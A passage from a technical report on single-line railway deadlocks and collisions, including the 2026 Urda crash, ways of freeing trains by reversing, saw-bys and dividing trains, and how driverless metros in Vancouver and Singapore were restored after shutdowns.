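The first order came five minutes after the failure. If locating each train takes one minute, a single controller calling six drivers would not have finished by then. Working train detection equipment could have sped this up, but a controller who relied on the display alone would have had no second source for the trains' positions.

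Sáiz-Pardo reports that a fifth train also travelled in the area, although the rules required a complete halt on the affected section. A train towards Madrid stood for about 13 minutes at kilometre 125.2, set off about a minute before the collision, and finally stopped about 2 km from the wreckage. Its average speeds were between 34 and 73 km/h, much lower than the Renfe train's.

### Two drivers who questioned their orders

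The Renfe driver seems to have had a reason to doubt the order. *El maquinista del AVE alertó al centro de control de Atocha* (Pastor, 2026) describes recordings in which the driver told the control centre that the system was detecting a train on the track. The centre authorised the driver to continue. According to the same recordings, the Iryo driver had already reported being stopped at Urda.

The Iryo driver may have tried to warn the control centre again. *La caja negra del Iryo muestra que la maquinista trató de reportar* (laSexta, 2026) reports that the train's recorder shows three or four unanswered attempts to reach the centre in the minutes before the collision. This is consistent with the earlier report, since a driver can get through once and then fail to do so again. A controller who is busy with other calls can miss an urgent one, so drivers need a priority channel for reporting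 danger.

The driver of another Iryo train, travelling from Seville towards Madrid about 50 km away, stopped a similar mistake by refusing an instruction to run at normal speed. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) adds that the driver said the running could not be "normal" and that the control centre agreed.

According to these accounts, both drivers raised a problem, but only one got the order changed. The recordings were leaked to the press, and short extracts may omit what came before or after. Still, a rule could make the result depend less on how firmly a driver speaks. An authority to move would lapse if the driver reported anything that conflicted with it. If the driver reported a train ahead, for example, the controller would have to locate that train before issuing a new authority.

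### The minister and the unions

Óscar Puente, then transport minister, blamed the decision to let the Renfe train go. He called it erroneous and "inexplicable" because another train was standing ahead and a stop signal was active, ABC News reports. Diario de Navarra's *Óscar Puente señala a los controladores* (2026) also reports his claim that the control-room screens were working and that the order broke basic rules. However, Ordóñez's *Puente ve «inexplicable» que Control diera paso al AVE* (2026) reports that on the day of the collision he said he was not assigning responsibility to anyone for the moment.

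It is still unclear how the red and green signals fit together. Diario Sabemos' *Un aviso sin respuesta, una señal en verde y un AVE* (2026) includes a green signal in its summary of the minister's account. The two signals may have been at different places or shown at different times. AITAT collected the interlocking's event logs at Urda, which should help to settle this. The minister also acknowledged a one-year delay in installing ERTMS, the European system that is to replace LZB. López (2026) judged, in *Puente reconstruye minuto a minuto el accidente sin despejar todas las incógnitas*, that the minute-by-minute account the minister gave parliament on 3 November still left questions about the causes open.

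Unions accept that a person may have made a mistake, but object to treating that as the whole explanation. The controllers' union SCF told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that too few staff were handling too much work while safety systems kept failing. The drivers' union SEMAF said that LZB, about three decades old, had repeatedly gone out of service and should have been replaced earlier. A month after the collision, controllers at the Atocha centre in Madrid said that train numbers had grown since the market opened to competition, without a matching increase in staff. RTVE's *Los controladores de Atocha denuncian saturación en la red del AVE* (2026) also reports that they objected to the leaked recordings.

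The claim about repeated failures has some support. Gómez (2026), in *Los dos trenes del choque de Urda tuvieron otro incidente*, found that a signalling outage had affected the same two services at the same place in September. However, one outage does not establish how often LZB failed, and it may have involved other equipment.

The two explanations are compatible, since the order may have been wrong and a heavy workload may have made such an error more likely. Testing the unions' argument would require knowing how many calls and trains the controller was handling at 8:36, and whether anybody was available to help. The controller who gave the order has used the right not to testify, according to RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026).

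Progress since October has been slow. On 4 November, El Español's *Bajo la sombra de Transportes y con la plantilla a la mitad* (2026) described AITAT as half-staffed and still based in the transport ministry, which Puente had just left. By 2 December, AITAT's railway branch was still short of staff, and it was sending air and maritime specialists to Urda. The line through Urda had been without service for five weeks and had no reopening date. Because the closure followed a fatal collision, it does not show how long recovery from a deadlock takes.

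### A warning about a single check

Spanish investigators had already identified the danger of relying on one person. In 2025 CIAF, the commission that AITAT replaced, warned that human error could cause a collision because a visual check was the "only barrier", and called for measures to prevent it. Diario de Navarra's *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026) reported the warning after Urda. RTVE reported another 2025 warning by CIAF, about systemic shortcomings in communications with trains.

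Such communications failed in May 2025, when a train passed a stop signal at Cortes de Navarra, in northern Spain, in an incident that CIAF investigated. Three seconds after the train stopped at the platform, the controller changed its exit signal from clear to stop so that another train could overtake. The controller then told the wrong driver about the change, one whose train was entering a different station. Neither the controller nor this driver confirmed the location or the name of the signal.

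The driver at Cortes de Navarra did not notice the change and set off 25 seconds after it. The train passed the signal 17 seconds later. Neither the controller nor the driver had caught the error when ASFA, a Spanish system that brakes trains at signals, applied the emergency brake at 54 km/h.

Part of the problem was the call system, which automatically cancelled the controller's train selection whenever a new train entered the area. CIAF also found that staff did not consistently follow the communication rules. A full read-back would probably have exposed the mistake, because the driver who took the call was nowhere near the signal.

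### The near-collision at Los Gavilanes

On 16 May 2011, a high-speed train ran without automatic protection at Los Gavilanes, near Madrid, on the same line as the Urda collision. It had left Atocha for Valencia with its ASFA equipment disconnected because of a fault, and it also failed to pick up the LZB transmission. LZB was unavailable to just this one train, whereas at Urda it was unavailable along a whole stretch of line.

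CIAF reconstructed the approach to the stop signal from the train's recorder and the control centre's recordings:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:01:54 | The train passes a warning signal at 78 km/h, about 2.5 km before the stop signal |
| 19:02:34 | The control centre calls the driver to ask whether the train can use ERTMS further on |
| Before 19:03:22 | The train speeds up to 139 km/h, and the driver brakes about 380 m before the stop signal |
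| 19:03:22 | The train passes the stop signal at 132 km/h |
| 19:03:48 | The train stops, 1,366 m short of points that another train has been crossing |

The train took about 850 metres to stop and had come out of a tunnel almost 1,200 metres before the signal, so the driver could still have stopped in time by braking as it left the tunnel. CIAF found that the signal was easy to see and that the train never exceeded the 140 km/h allowed without ASFA. The speed limit therefore did not protect against a driver missing or forgetting the warning signal.

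The driver mentioned the state of the train, time pressure and calls in which the control centre asked why the train was losing time. Renfe also found that the centre and the driver had been in contact three times by company mobile phone. CIAF concluded mainly that the driver had not obeyed the signal, with the loss of LZB and ASFA as a contributing factor. It recommended only that communications with drivers stay within the rules, to avoid distracting them, especially during degraded working.

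The episode delayed the Valencia train by 69 minutes and three others by 17 minutes in total. These delays followed a protection failure and a near-collision, not a routing error. The calls about lost time concerned only a few minutes, and trying to save them may have contributed to a delay of more than an hour.

### A manual train among automatic ones at Kelana Jaya

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. On 24 May 2021, two of them collided head-on in a tunnel near KLCC station. One carried no passengers, and a staff member was driving it manually after a fault. The other was running automatically with 213 passengers. More than 200 people were injured, 47 of them seriously. Malaysia's transport ministry later attributed the collision to human error, saying the manually driven train had gone the wrong way.

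Running on sight gives much less protection in this situation, because only one train has a driver who can see the other. Early reports put the two speeds at about 20 and 40 km/h. At a combined 60 km/h, a driver who can see 200 metres ahead has 12 seconds between first seeing the other train and a collision. The driver may stop in that time, but this would not stop the automatic train.

A railway that mixes manual and automatic trains has to keep the automatic trains away before a manual train moves. If the manual train has stopped reporting its position, the control system also has to treat all the track that train could reach, in both directions, as occupied. For a deadlocked train at GoA4, that means blocking the track on both sides before a person drives it away, even if the planned move is only in one direction.

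### Choosing a check that can catch the error

A second check is useful only if it can succeed when the first one fails. Suppose controllers make a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 authorisations, and a second person catches nine out of ten. One authorisation in 10,000 would still be dangerous. If the second person simply trusts the first and catches only one mistake in ten, the figure would be nine in 10,000, barely below the ten in 10,000 expected without a second check.

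This is why the number of people in a control room is weak evidence that anyone checked an order. Igea, relying partly on unnamed sources, writes that at least five people at Atocha must have been responsible for monitoring the track and the two trains. Unless one of them was assigned to check the order before the driver received it, each could have assumed that someone else had.

The four cases call for different checks. The one for Urda is provisional, because the investigation is not finished.

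| Case | The error | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Urda | Permission for normal running towards a stationary train | A second controller compares the order with the track display before the driver receives it |
| Cortes de Navarra | A message to the wrong driver | The driver reads back the train number, station and signal |
| Los Gavilanes | Speeding up after a warning signal | Working ASFA, or a second person in the cab who calls out each signal |
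| Kelana Jaya | Driving in the wrong direction | The driver stops after a short distance and reports a track marker, while automatic trains stay where they are |

At Urda, a lower speed would also have given people more time to find the mistake. If the Renfe train had left at 8:43 and run on sight at 40 km/h, it would have covered less than 7 km by 8:53 and still been about 18 km from the Iryo train.

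These precautions take little time compared with the rest of a recovery. If a second controller needs one minute to check each authority, and each of the four trains at P and Q needs one authority, the checks add four minutes. The second controller can do some of them while another train is moving, as long as nobody shortens a check to make up for lost time.

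## Freeing the trains by reversing, using sidings and uncoupling

Once E2's driver has permission to move, the simplest way to break the deadlock is for E2 to back out of P and let W1 in. Staff have other options if that is impossible. The table lists six manoeuvres, from least to most disruptive.

| Manoeuvre | Staff | Permission | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a following train | The controller | None; the signal stays at stop | The train stops across points or a road crossing |
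| Reverse a short distance | A driver and somebody watching the leading end | To make the reverse move | Nobody sees an obstacle behind the train |
| Reverse to an earlier loop | The same, with people at road crossings | To make the reverse move, as far as the loop | Road traffic, or a train that has followed |
| Pass an overlong train at a short loop | Both crews | For each move through the loop | One train moves before the other is clear |
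| Divide a train | A driver and somebody to secure and uncouple wagons | To leave wagons on the line and return to them | The wagons roll away |
| Couple a rescue locomotive | Both drivers | To enter an occupied track | The locomotive hits the stopped train |

### Holding and reversing

Holding E3 at O keeps the line behind E2 free without sending anyone onto the track. If E3 has already left, it should at least stop well short of P. Union Pacific's *General Code of Operating Rules* (2025) requires a train waiting to meet or pass another to stop at least 400 feet (about 120 metres) from the signal or clearance point, if its length permits.

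Reversing is harder for a freight train because its locomotive is usually at the wrong end. The locomotive pushes the wagons, and the driver cannot see the track in front of the leading one. British railways call this propelling. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) publishes Britain's rule book, and RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Somebody acting as a shunter takes control of the movement.
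2. The driver and the shunter agree where the train will go, where it will stop and how they will control it. They can talk by radio throughout.
3. They make sure that the automatic brake is in use and tell the controller that the locomotive will be pushing.
4. The driver temporarily isolates the equipment that can brake the train at signals.
5. The train moves at no more than 20 mph (about 30 km/h), and the driver sounds the horn before each level crossing.

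The rules also list the situations in which staff may propel a train. Deadlock is not one of them, so E2's move would probably have to count as a shunting movement that passes no more than one main signal. If a train has a cab at each end, the driver can change ends instead of propelling, but still needs the controller's permission to go back along a single line.

Before a train reverses at Union Pacific, someone must see that the track is clear and will stay clear as far as the stopping place, and that the points are correctly set. That person then tells the driver how far to go. A person riding on a wagon may give the driver a distance of no more than 30 car lengths at a time. The train must stop within half the stated distance unless the driver hears further instructions, so it stops if the radio connection is lost. If E2's wagons are 20 metres long, 30 lengths is 600 metres, so a 900-metre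 reversal takes at least two messages.

Union Pacific's crews do not have to watch the leading end in a few situations. For example, a train may back up unwatched by up to its own length if the dispatcher gives permission. E2 is 800 metres long and has to back up about 900 metres, so this exception does not cover it.

E2 would take about 40 minutes to reverse all the way to O at 15 km/h, and would then have to cover the same 10 km again. Reversing that far is worthwhile only if E2 cannot safely stand just outside P, perhaps because it would block a road. Union Pacific's crews avoid blocking a public crossing for more than 10 minutes where practical. The longer reversal may cross several roads, and a train that pushes wagons over a crossing usually needs an employee on the ground to warn traffic.

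### Passing trains that do not fit

Backing up does not help if the nearby loops are too short for the trains to pass normally. North American crews have a manoeuvre for this called a saw-by. *How a saw-by works* (Otte, 2022) explains it for model-railway builders, drawing on full-size railway practice.

The simple version works when only one of the trains is too long. Suppose a 900-metre eastbound train and a 600-metre westbound train meet at a loop that holds 700 metres:

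1. The eastbound train pulls as far as it can into one track of the loop. Its last 200 metres remain on the single track to the west.
2. The westbound train enters the other track and stops short of the western points.
3. Staff reset the eastern points, and the eastbound train draws out behind the westbound one until its rear has cleared the western points.
4. Staff reset the western points, and the westbound train leaves.

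The crews need this manoeuvre only if the longer train arrives first. If the shorter train arrives first, it can wait in the loop while the longer one passes. Software that has the correct train lengths could change the order of arrival to avoid a saw-by.

When neither train fits in the loop, the crews have to divide one of them. In this "double saw-by", train A leaves its rear part on the single track and takes its front part into the loop. Train B passes on the other track, and A's front part pulls out behind it and moves well clear. B then couples to the wagons that A left, backs up with them, and leaves them on the track beside the loop. B uncouples, runs past them through the loop and continues its journey. Finally, A's front part backs up and collects its wagons.

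Otte writes that dispatchers preferred to have trains meet at a longer loop or to leave part of a train on a nearby siding. Walking takes much of the time. A contributor to the online discussion *Long trains, short sidings* works out how train B could carry train A's crew member back to the wagons, leaving only half a train length to walk. The contributor also suggests equipping locomotives with motorcycles.

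### Dividing a train safely

A divided train has to leave wagons standing without a locomotive. Union Pacific's procedure has four main parts:

1. The crew applies enough handbrakes to hold the wagons, and blocks the wheels if the handbrakes are not enough.
2. The crew or the dispatcher keeps other trains from coming between the wagons and the returning front part.
3. The front part returns at restricted speed and couples at no more than 4 mph (about 6 km/h).
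4. On a slope, the crew keeps the handbrakes on until the air brakes have fully recharged.

The number of handbrakes depends on the weight of the wagons and the slope. For wagons of mass $m$ on a gradient $i$, with handbrakes that can each hold a force $F$, the crew needs at least

$$n = \frac{mgi}{F}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose that the rear half of E2 has 20 wagons weighing 1,600 tonnes in total, that the gradient is 1 per cent, and that each handbrake holds 20 kilonewtons. The slope pulls on the wagons with about 157 kilonewtons, so eight handbrakes would just hold them and ten would leave some margin. A 2 per cent gradient would double the number.

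Two accidents show why the crew cannot rely on the air brakes for this job. Both followed emergency stops on slopes, not routing errors, and neither train had been deliberately divided.

In 2019, a freight train ran away near Field, British Columbia, and its three crew members died. The air brakes leaked for three hours until they could no longer hold the train, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19C0015*. The board's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) says the crew relied on retainers, valves that keep some air in the brake cylinders, which they set on 84 cars. About 10 minutes after a relief crew took over, the train began to roll, and it reached 53 mph (85 km/h).

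Canadian crews must now apply handbrakes immediately after an emergency stop on a gradient of 1.8 per cent or more, before recharging the air brakes. This rule comes from an order that the transport ministry issued after the accident, according to the TSB's *Release of investigation report R19C0015* (2022).

The other runaway happened in Western Australia on 5 November 2018. A connector between two cars of a BHP iron-ore train came apart, and the brakes stopped the train automatically. The train was 2.86 km long, weighed 42,500 tonnes and had one driver, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB's) *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). The driver got down and started applying handbrakes to the 268 ore cars. Just walking the length of the train at 4 km/h would have taken 43 minutes.

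Rail Express' *Crew went to wrong train prior to BHP derailment* reports that a maintenance gang BHP sent to help with a loaded ore train went to the wrong train. According to ATSB, an empty ore train had stopped on the neighbouring track. The loaded train then rolled away with nobody on board, and BHP deliberately derailed it, destroying 245 ore cars and 2 km of track. ATSB found that unclear communication of a safety-critical action contributed to the runaway, along with weaknesses in assessing risk and managing changes.

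Staff could make the same mistake at P, where E1 and E2 stand side by side. The controller should give the locomotive number as well as the track, and the person on the ground should read the number on the locomotive back to the controller before touching a brake.

### Bringing a rescue locomotive

Rescue locomotives are mainly for trains that have broken down, but one could also help with a deadlock. If it coupled to the west end of E2, it could pull the train out of P with a driver at the leading end. Under RSSB's *Train stopped by train failure* (2026), the rescue goes as follows:

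1. The driver of the stopped train and the controller agree its exact location, the kind of help it needs and the direction from which help will come. They also agree that it will not move.
2. The controller connects the two drivers by radio, unless the rescuing driver can already see the stopped train clearly.
3. If necessary, the controller authorises the rescuing driver to pass the signal protecting the stopped train.
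4. The rescuing driver approaches at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), ready to stop short of any obstruction.
5. The rescuing driver makes sure that the trains are coupled and that the automatic brake is connected, if the two systems are compatible.

The radio call makes the work safer and quicker. Under the older method, drivers had to place detonators, which are small explosive warnings, on the track. Barbara Smith of RSSB explains that the change keeps drivers off the line.

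The nearest spare locomotive might be E3's. It could cover the 10 km from O to P in 15 minutes at 40 km/h, but the crew would first have to secure E3's wagons. The railway would then have to put two trains back together, so this option comes last in the table.

### How long the manual work takes

Operating rules set speeds and the order of steps, but generally not how long each step should take. Railway News' *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany* gives 2 to 5 minutes per wagon for Europe's screw coupling, a figure it attributes to the International Union of Railways. A worker has to stand between the wagons to connect the coupling. The figure comes from ordinary freight work, so coupling in the dark beside a blocked line after a routing error could well take longer.

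Under RSSB's rules, the driver of a locomotive-hauled train must test that the brake works through the whole train after coupling a vehicle. Uncoupling also requires a test, unless the vehicle is removed from the extreme rear. E2's front half could therefore leave without a test, but the rejoined train would need one.

The FRA, the American rail safety regulator, describes a short test of this kind. The crew charges the brake pipe to at least 60 pounds per square inch (psi) at the rear, lowers the pressure by 20 psi, and checks that the last car's brake applies. The crew then releases the brake and confirms that the pressure at the rear has recovered. Charging time varies with the train's length, the temperature and any leaks, so a standard duration would be of little use.

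### What a digital coupler shortens

Europe's digital automatic coupler joins wagons and connects their brake pipe, electric power and data at the same time, without anyone standing between them. Europe's Rail's *Towards Digital Rail Freight* rates it at technology readiness level 7 out of 9.

Several trials have tested whether the digital automatic coupler withstands everyday use. The news site RAILTARGET reports that a German test train covered more than 9,000 km with prototype couplers. The operator ÖBB Rail Cargo Group says the coupler proved highly robust in winter tests in Austria (Booth, 2026, *ÖBB Rail Cargo Group reports positive Digital Automatic Coupling (DAC) tests*).

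A demonstration train in Switzerland is more relevant to a deadlock. Europe's Rail reports that the train tested automatic uncoupling and automated brake tests under real operating conditions, and also checked automatically which wagons were in the train and whether any had come loose. These functions could shorten the work of uncoupling, recoupling, testing the brakes and confirming that the train is complete.

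Staff at Warstein in Germany have to split trains in two for loading, and the coupler should eventually let them uncouple at the push of a button. The wagons there already have power and data cables, but RAILTARGET reports that the electrical parts are not yet active. Europe's Rail's *Demonstration of the Next Generation Towards Full Digital Freight Train Operations* (2026) announces a direct comparison with the screw coupling, scheduled for September 2026 in Berlin.

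The digital coupler would save little time in dividing E2, which involves uncoupling and recoupling at just one place. By comparison, joining 40 wagons by hand takes between 80 minutes and more than three hours, at 2 to 5 minutes each. The digital coupler also doesn't help in a rescue if the locomotive has only a screw coupling. Europe's Rail's *First locomotive with Hybrid-DACs of two manufacturers successfully tested* (2026) describes a possible solution, a DB Cargo locomotive with hybrid couplers that can work with both kinds of wagon.

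### If E2 can back out of P

In the simpler case, the controller has held E3 at O and the track between O and P is empty. E2 stands with its rear just inside the points at the west end of P. It reverses 900 metres, which leaves about 100 metres between its front and the points.

E2 has a driver and an assistant, much as an American freight train has an engineer and a conductor. Timing starts when the driver is ready to receive permission. The slow moves are calculated at 15 km/h, so 900 metres takes 3.6 minutes, rounded up to 4. W1 is assumed to run 10 km at 60 km/h. All the other durations are assumptions.

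| Step | Minutes | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Block the neighbouring track so that the assistant can walk beside E2 | 2 | 0–2 |
| Assistant walks 800 m to the rear at 4 km/h | 12 | 2–14 |
| Agree the move, then give and read back the authority | 3 | 14–17 |
| E2 backs 900 m | 4 | 17–21 |
| Controller sets W1's route, and W1 runs from Q to P | 11 | 21–32 |
| E1 leaves for Q and clears P | 3 | 32–35 |
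| E2 returns to P on E1's old track | 4 | 35–39 |
| Controller sets W1's route to O, and W1 leaves | 1 | 39–40 |

The deadlock ends after 40 minutes. Preparing the reversal takes 17 minutes, more than four times as long as the reversal itself. The assistant can walk back to the locomotive during the 14 minutes that E2 is outside P.

W1's driver needs to take care on arrival, because E2 is standing just beyond the far end of the loop. If W1 failed to stop in time, it would run through the points towards E2, so the controller should tell the driver about E2 before W1 leaves Q.

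### If E3 stands in the way

If nobody cancels E3's route in time and E3 stops 500 metres west of P, E2 no longer has room to get clear, because it needs more than 800 metres.

The controller should first look for another train that can reverse. If E3 can back up far enough, E2's assistant could walk along it and watch its rear, which would add about 12 minutes of walking. Alternatively, W2 could back out of the east end of Q. E1 could then take W2's place at Q, and W1 could take E1's place at P. Neither option requires uncoupling a train. For this example, suppose that steep slopes behind E3 and east of Q make both reversals unsafe.

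P also has a 450-metre dead-end siding, which trains can reach from both tracks at the east end. E2 backs up just over 400 metres, so that its rear half is outside P but still short of E3. The assistant secures the rear half there, and the front half, once uncoupled, runs forward into the siding. W1 can now enter P on E2's old track, and E1 can leave for Q. The front half then backs through E1's old track and rejoins the rear.

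Rejoining E2 does not free W1, because E3 still stands between P and O. If E2 stopped at P, both tracks would be full again, with W1 and E3 blocking each other. E2 therefore has to continue to Q so that E3 can enter P behind it. This works only if E1 has already left Q towards the east, so the controller must make sure E1 has somewhere to go before anyone uncouples E2.

The calculation uses the same assumptions as before, with ten handbrakes at one minute each. Recoupling takes 5 minutes, the upper end of the published range. The 15 minutes for recharging and testing the brakes is an assumption.

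| Step | Minutes | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the reversal as before | 17 | 0–17 |
| E2 backs just over 400 m | 2 | 17–19 |
| Assistant walks 400 m forward from the rear, applying ten handbrakes | 16 | 19–35 |
| Check that the handbrakes hold, then uncouple | 5 | 35–40 |
| Front half enters the siding | 5 | 40–45 |
| W1 runs from Q to P | 11 | 45–56 |
| E1 leaves for Q and clears P | 3 | 56–59 |
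| Front half receives permission and backs slowly to the rear half | 7 | 59–66 |
| Recouple and reconnect the brake pipe | 5 | 66–71 |
| Recharge and test the brakes while the assistant walks to the rear | 15 | 71–86 |
| Assistant walks 400 m forward, releasing the handbrakes | 16 | 86–102 |
| Assistant walks the last 400 m to the locomotive | 6 | 102–108 |
| E2 leaves for Q and clears P | 5 | 108–113 |
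| E3 enters P | 5 | 113–118 |
| Controller sets W1's route to O, and W1 leaves | 1 | 118–119 |

Dividing E2 takes 119 minutes, almost three times as long as backing the whole train out. The extra 79 minutes result from failing to cancel one route in time, which would have taken about a minute according to the earlier timeline.

If the handover takes 9 minutes, as in the earlier timeline for GoA2, W1 leaves P 49 minutes after the controller notices the deadlock in the simpler case and 128 minutes after in the harder one. If it takes 48 minutes, as for a GoA4 train without remote driving, W1 leaves after 88 and 167 minutes respectively. At GoA4, the railway would also have to send two people, because E2 would have no assistant on board.

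### The input that matters most

The next table shows how many minutes each case gains if one input becomes twice as bad.

| Change | Whole train reverses | Train divides |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant walks at 2 km/h, not 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Crew needs 20 handbrakes, not 10 | – | 20 |
| Recharging and testing the brakes takes 30 minutes, not 15 | – | 15 |
| W1 runs at 30 km/h, not 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Uncoupling and recoupling take 10 minutes each, not 5 | – | 10 |
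| E2 makes its slow moves at 7.5 km/h, not 15 | 7 | 9 |

Walking speed affects the recovery time most in both cases. Two kilometres an hour is a realistic pace on loose stones in the dark, and a longer train would add time in a similar way to slow walking. Reversing faster would be the wrong way to save time, since even doubling E2's speed to the British limit would save less than four minutes when the whole train reverses.

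A second assistant would help much more. If that person were already near the rear of E2 when timing began, the first 12-minute walk would be unnecessary. The controller could also send W1 to wait outside P while the crew divided E2, which would save about 9 minutes. But if the front half failed to reach the siding, W1 would be stuck on the single track and might have to back up to Q.

The digital coupler alone would save little time. If it cut uncoupling and recoupling from 5 minutes to 1 and the brake work from 15 minutes to 10, the divided-train case would still take 106 minutes, because the assistant would have to walk along the rear half to apply and release the handbrakes. After the Field accident, TSB (2022) recommended that Canadian railways install automatic parking brakes on freight cars. If E2 had these as well, with controls in the cab, the total would fall to about 74 minutes.

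## Returning trains to automatic operation and rebuilding the service

The deadlock ends when W1 leaves P, but the service is still disrupted. Automatic routing is still off around the three loops, and E2's driver is driving manually. Other trains have been collecting at both ends of the line, and crews due to work later trains are still on the ones that were stuck. The controller cannot simply switch everything back on, because the software may have wrong data about some trains and still contains the rule that caused the deadlock.

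### Handing back in stages

A train can run under ATO over routes that the controller sets by hand. The railway can therefore restore automatic driving before it trusts the routing software again. A cautious order is:

1. The controller confirms that everyone has left the track and that no wagons remain where the software expects free space.
2. The controller checks each train's identity, position and length with its driver or with staff on site.
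3. The control system locates each train again.
4. Planners revise the timetable, check it for deadlock, load it into the routing software and send the new routes and times to the trains.
5. The control system gives each train a new authority to move. The driver, or the control room at GoA4, checks the onboard equipment and engages ATO.
6. Staff run the routing software without letting it set routes, and compare its choices with the controller's.
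7. The controller turns automatic routing on in one area, watches the first few trains pass through, and then extends it.

Train lengths need particular care after an unusual move. If E2 has left half its wagons in the siding at P, the software has to record that the train is now 400 metres long and the siding is full. ATO may disengage again if anyone engages it before the train has received its new routes.

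### How the same rule could block the line again

Suppose the controller turns the unchanged software back on as W1 leaves P. E2 is at P beside a free track, and E1 and W2 are at Q. E3 is waiting at O, and another westbound train, W3, is waiting at the next loop east of Q. Once W1 reaches O, the software sends E3 to the free track at P. E1 leaves Q for the east, and the software assigns the track it vacated to W3. E2 and E3 now fill P, W2 and W3 fill Q, and the line is deadlocked again.

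Staff can test a correction by loading the positions from just before the original mistake and checking whether the software still requests the same route. They should then repeat the test with the current positions, because a correction that works for W2 might not work for W3.

If the supplier cannot correct the rule that day, the limit of three trains in P and Q combined can serve as temporary protection. E3 would have to wait at O until E1 had left Q, and then only one of E3 and W3 could enter. The controller can check this limit by counting trains, but the limit does not protect the neighbouring loops.

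### Two shutdowns in Vancouver

The most detailed account of returning driverless trains to service comes from Vancouver's SkyTrain, a GoA4 metro that shut down twice in July 2014. Each time, the central computers lost contact with the trains, which stopped automatically. Neither shutdown followed a routing error. The regional transport authority, TransLink, commissioned McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014) of both events. At the time, the two affected lines ran up to 58 trains, as little as 108 seconds apart.

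On 17 July, a circuit board failed in one of the four computers that controlled train movements. The spare boards had different connectors, so staff eventually took one from a training simulator.

On 21 July, an electrician working on a power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. Most screens in the control room went dark and the phones failed. The trains kept running, but staff assumed they had stopped. Thirteen minutes later, staff reset the panel, which briefly cut power to the train control computers and stopped every train on the two lines. If staff had known the trains were still moving, they could have used the software to bring them all into stations first.

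| Event | 17 July, one control area | 21 July, all four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stop | 16:38 | 12:25 |
| Staff reach the first train | 17:02 | Not given |
| Evacuation ends | 18:38 | About 3 hours after the stop |
| Computers work again | 19:50 | 13:13 |
| Normal service resumes | 22:33 | 17:17 |
| Total | 5 hours 55 minutes | 4 hours 52 minutes |

On 21 July, the computers were working again after 48 minutes, but normal service took another four hours. The control system had lost its record of where the trains were. Staff had to find each train, check that the track was clear, drive the train manually to a detection loop and enter it into the computer again. This took up to 10 minutes per train on 17 July, but staff had cut it to 5 by 21 July. Repeating the process for 58 trains, one after another, would take 4 hours 50 minutes at 5 minutes each. The recovery took less time than that,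 even though the evacuation took up much of the afternoon, so some of the work probably overlapped.

Staff reached the first train on 17 July after 24 minutes, half the time assumed earlier for a GoA4 train on the line through P. SkyTrain has closely spaced stations and a walkway beside the track, so staff on a remote freight line would be unlikely to reach a train as quickly. But only about 40 attendants and supervisors were on duty across the SkyTrain network. A rule also allowed them to drive only one train manually at a time, so an attendant who had reached a train might still have to wait for permission to move it.

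About 30 minutes after the trains stopped, passengers began opening the doors and walking out. The control centre then had to cut the power, so trains in that section could no longer move and lost their ventilation. This encouraged more people to leave. Some of those who stayed on board waited nearly two hours. McNeil Management Services estimated that an unauthorised evacuation of just one train can delay normal service by more than an hour.

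### What TransLink changed

The review made 20 recommendations. *Making progress on improving the reliability of SkyTrain* (Pachal, 2016) reports that TransLink had implemented nine by 6 June 2016, although eight of these are listed as complete and one as no longer required. The table shows the recommendations most relevant to recovery.

| Recommendation | Status in June 2016 |
|---|---|
| Restart trains automatically after lost contact | Business case and quotes in preparation |
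| Allow staff to drive several trains manually at once | Complete |
| Work on critical control equipment only outside service hours | Complete |
| Position staff so that they can reach trains quickly | Complete, with 30 part-time staff added at peak times |
| Provide backups for critical equipment | Draft feasibility study complete |
| Separate important systems so that one failure does not disable others | Design review nearly complete |
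| Update manuals and procedures | Due by June 2017 |
| Install cameras along the whole system | No longer required |

The other five completed items covered alerts for managers, staff visibility, the call centre and website, messages on buses, and telling passengers which train windows open. TransLink later dealt with at least part of two more items by installing over 1,400 speakers and 280 information screens in stations, according to Mass Transit's *TransLink completes modernization of 1980s-era SkyTrain technology* (2021).

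Automatic restart would have addressed the longest part of the 21 July recovery. It was available when SkyTrain's control software was upgraded in 1994, but the installed version did not include it. The review estimated that adding it would take three years and cost about C$5 million. TransLink was more cautious and was aiming for 2020, according to the Cloverdale Reporter's *Fast SkyTrain restart five years away* (2015). Its vice-president of communications, Colleen Brennan, said that a supplier would have to develop the function specifically for SkyTrain, after fibre-optic cables had replaced copper ones along the tracks.

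It is unclear whether the function ever came into use. Work on the communications cabling continues, and TransLink's *Building Capacity for the Future* gives 2028 as the expected completion date.

A power surge in October 2015 was an early test of the other changes. It stopped 19 trains on the Expo Line, 12 of them between stations, and staff again had to drive those 12 to stations and re-enter them in the computer. The disruption lasted up to two and a quarter hours, or about 7 minutes per stopped train. Only one person walked onto the track, which TransLink attributed to better announcements. The shorter disruption is weaker evidence of improvement, because far fewer trains stopped than on 21 July.

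### When service is only partly back

A power failure at about 11:00 on 12 August 2025 affected 11 stations on Singapore's North East Line, which is also driverless. The operator SBS Transit's *Train Service resumed on North East Line while recovery works continue* (2025) reports that trains were serving some of those stations again by 12:50 and the whole line by 14:10. The Land Transport Authority (LTA, 2025) traced the failure to two faults at a voltage transformer in a depot substation.

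The same failure stopped two smaller driverless lines, at Sengkang and Punggol. Loi, Koh and Andres (2025), in *NEL and Sengkang-Punggol LRT services disrupted by power fault*, report that Sengkang's trains were running again at 15:34 and Punggol's at 16:04. But at 17:20 SBS Transit announced that each line would use only one track during the evening peak, and full service did not return until 21:20. Sengkang's recovery therefore took about four and a half hours if measured to when trains ran again, or more than ten if measured to the return of full service.

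After 15 disruptions in three months, Singapore's LTA and rail operators set up a taskforce. One of its subjects was how to avoid letting passengers off between stations, because letting them onto the track lengthens recovery, according to Southeast Asia Infra's *Singapore LTA forms task force with SMRT and SBS Transit* (2025).

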